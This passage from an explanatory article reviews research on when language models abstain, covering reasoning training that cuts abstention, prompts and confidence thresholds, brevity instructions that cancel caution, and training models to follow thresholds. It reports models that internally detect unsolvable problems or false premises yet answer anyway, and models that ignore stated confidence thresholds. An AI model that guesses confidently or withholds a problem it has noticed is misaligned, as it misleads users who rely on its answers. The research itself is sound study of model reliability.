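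Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, and models got worse even in maths and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning most directly. Such training usually rewards correct solutions to problems that have one, so a model may learn that every problem has a solution. Kalai and colleagues blame the same incentive for guessing in general, but AbstentionBench doesn't test this explanation.

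The system prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues tried increased abstention while adding few unwarranted abstentions. This is a much better tradeoff than in Moon's test, probably because the model can detect a missing fact or false premise from the question itself. The prompt also described what to look for, whereas a threshold gives the model only a number.

A model can detect a problem without reporting it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues saw similar behaviour in small reasoning models. Instructing these models to report any problem before starting on a solution might help more than another warning that problems may exist. None of these studies compares the two approaches.

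### Why similar instructions have different effects

An instruction to be careful works best when the error is already in the prompt. In the medical cases, the model only has to doubt a name it is given, such as serum neurostatin. A question about an obscure singer's birthplace contains no error, so the model can avoid a wrong answer only by judging whether it knows the birthplace.

Models have some ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measured the average probability that models gave to the words of their answers. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. The signal was present even in a model with a billion parameters. It is useful but far from perfect, and it does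 not help with the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

A prompt doesn't necessarily make the model use this signal. The checkpoints in Moon's test largely ignored the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability, so better self-knowledge alone would not have fixed their decisions. An instruction can also make a model abstain more often without making it better at selecting when to abstain. When Moon had the separate check answer exactly as many questions as the models did under the "I abstain" line, it was about as accurate as they were. With that line, the models therefore seem to have selected reasonably well which questions to answer, but they answered far too few.

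Other instructions in the prompt can cancel the request for caution. The sentence about "facts you are sure of" failed in the experiment by Ivgi and colleagues, where the prompt also demanded 25 items. In Moon's test, asking for a reply of a few words cut abstentions under the basic rule from 20% to 9%. Similarly, in the Phare results, instructions to be brief made many models worse at rejecting false premises. A user who wants the model to abstain should therefore remove conflicting quotas and length limits, or state that "I don't know" satisfies them.

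Training also affects the result. GPT-5 was more likely than GPT-4o to accept false information by default, yet it improved much more when warned. The abstracts of the two medical studies don't explain the difference, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so neither result predicts what a current model will do.

Developers can train a model to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. A fixed penalty for errors during training teaches only one level of caution, which may be too low for medicine and too high for brainstorming. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) varied the threshold from prompt to prompt and based the reward on it. A single model learned to behave differently at different thresholds.

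Moon had less success with a simpler method, training OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain. After training on examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A second version, trained at four thresholds, did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But both versions lost their caution when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. They then answered more than 90% of questions at the 75% threshold, where the first version had normally answered 1%.
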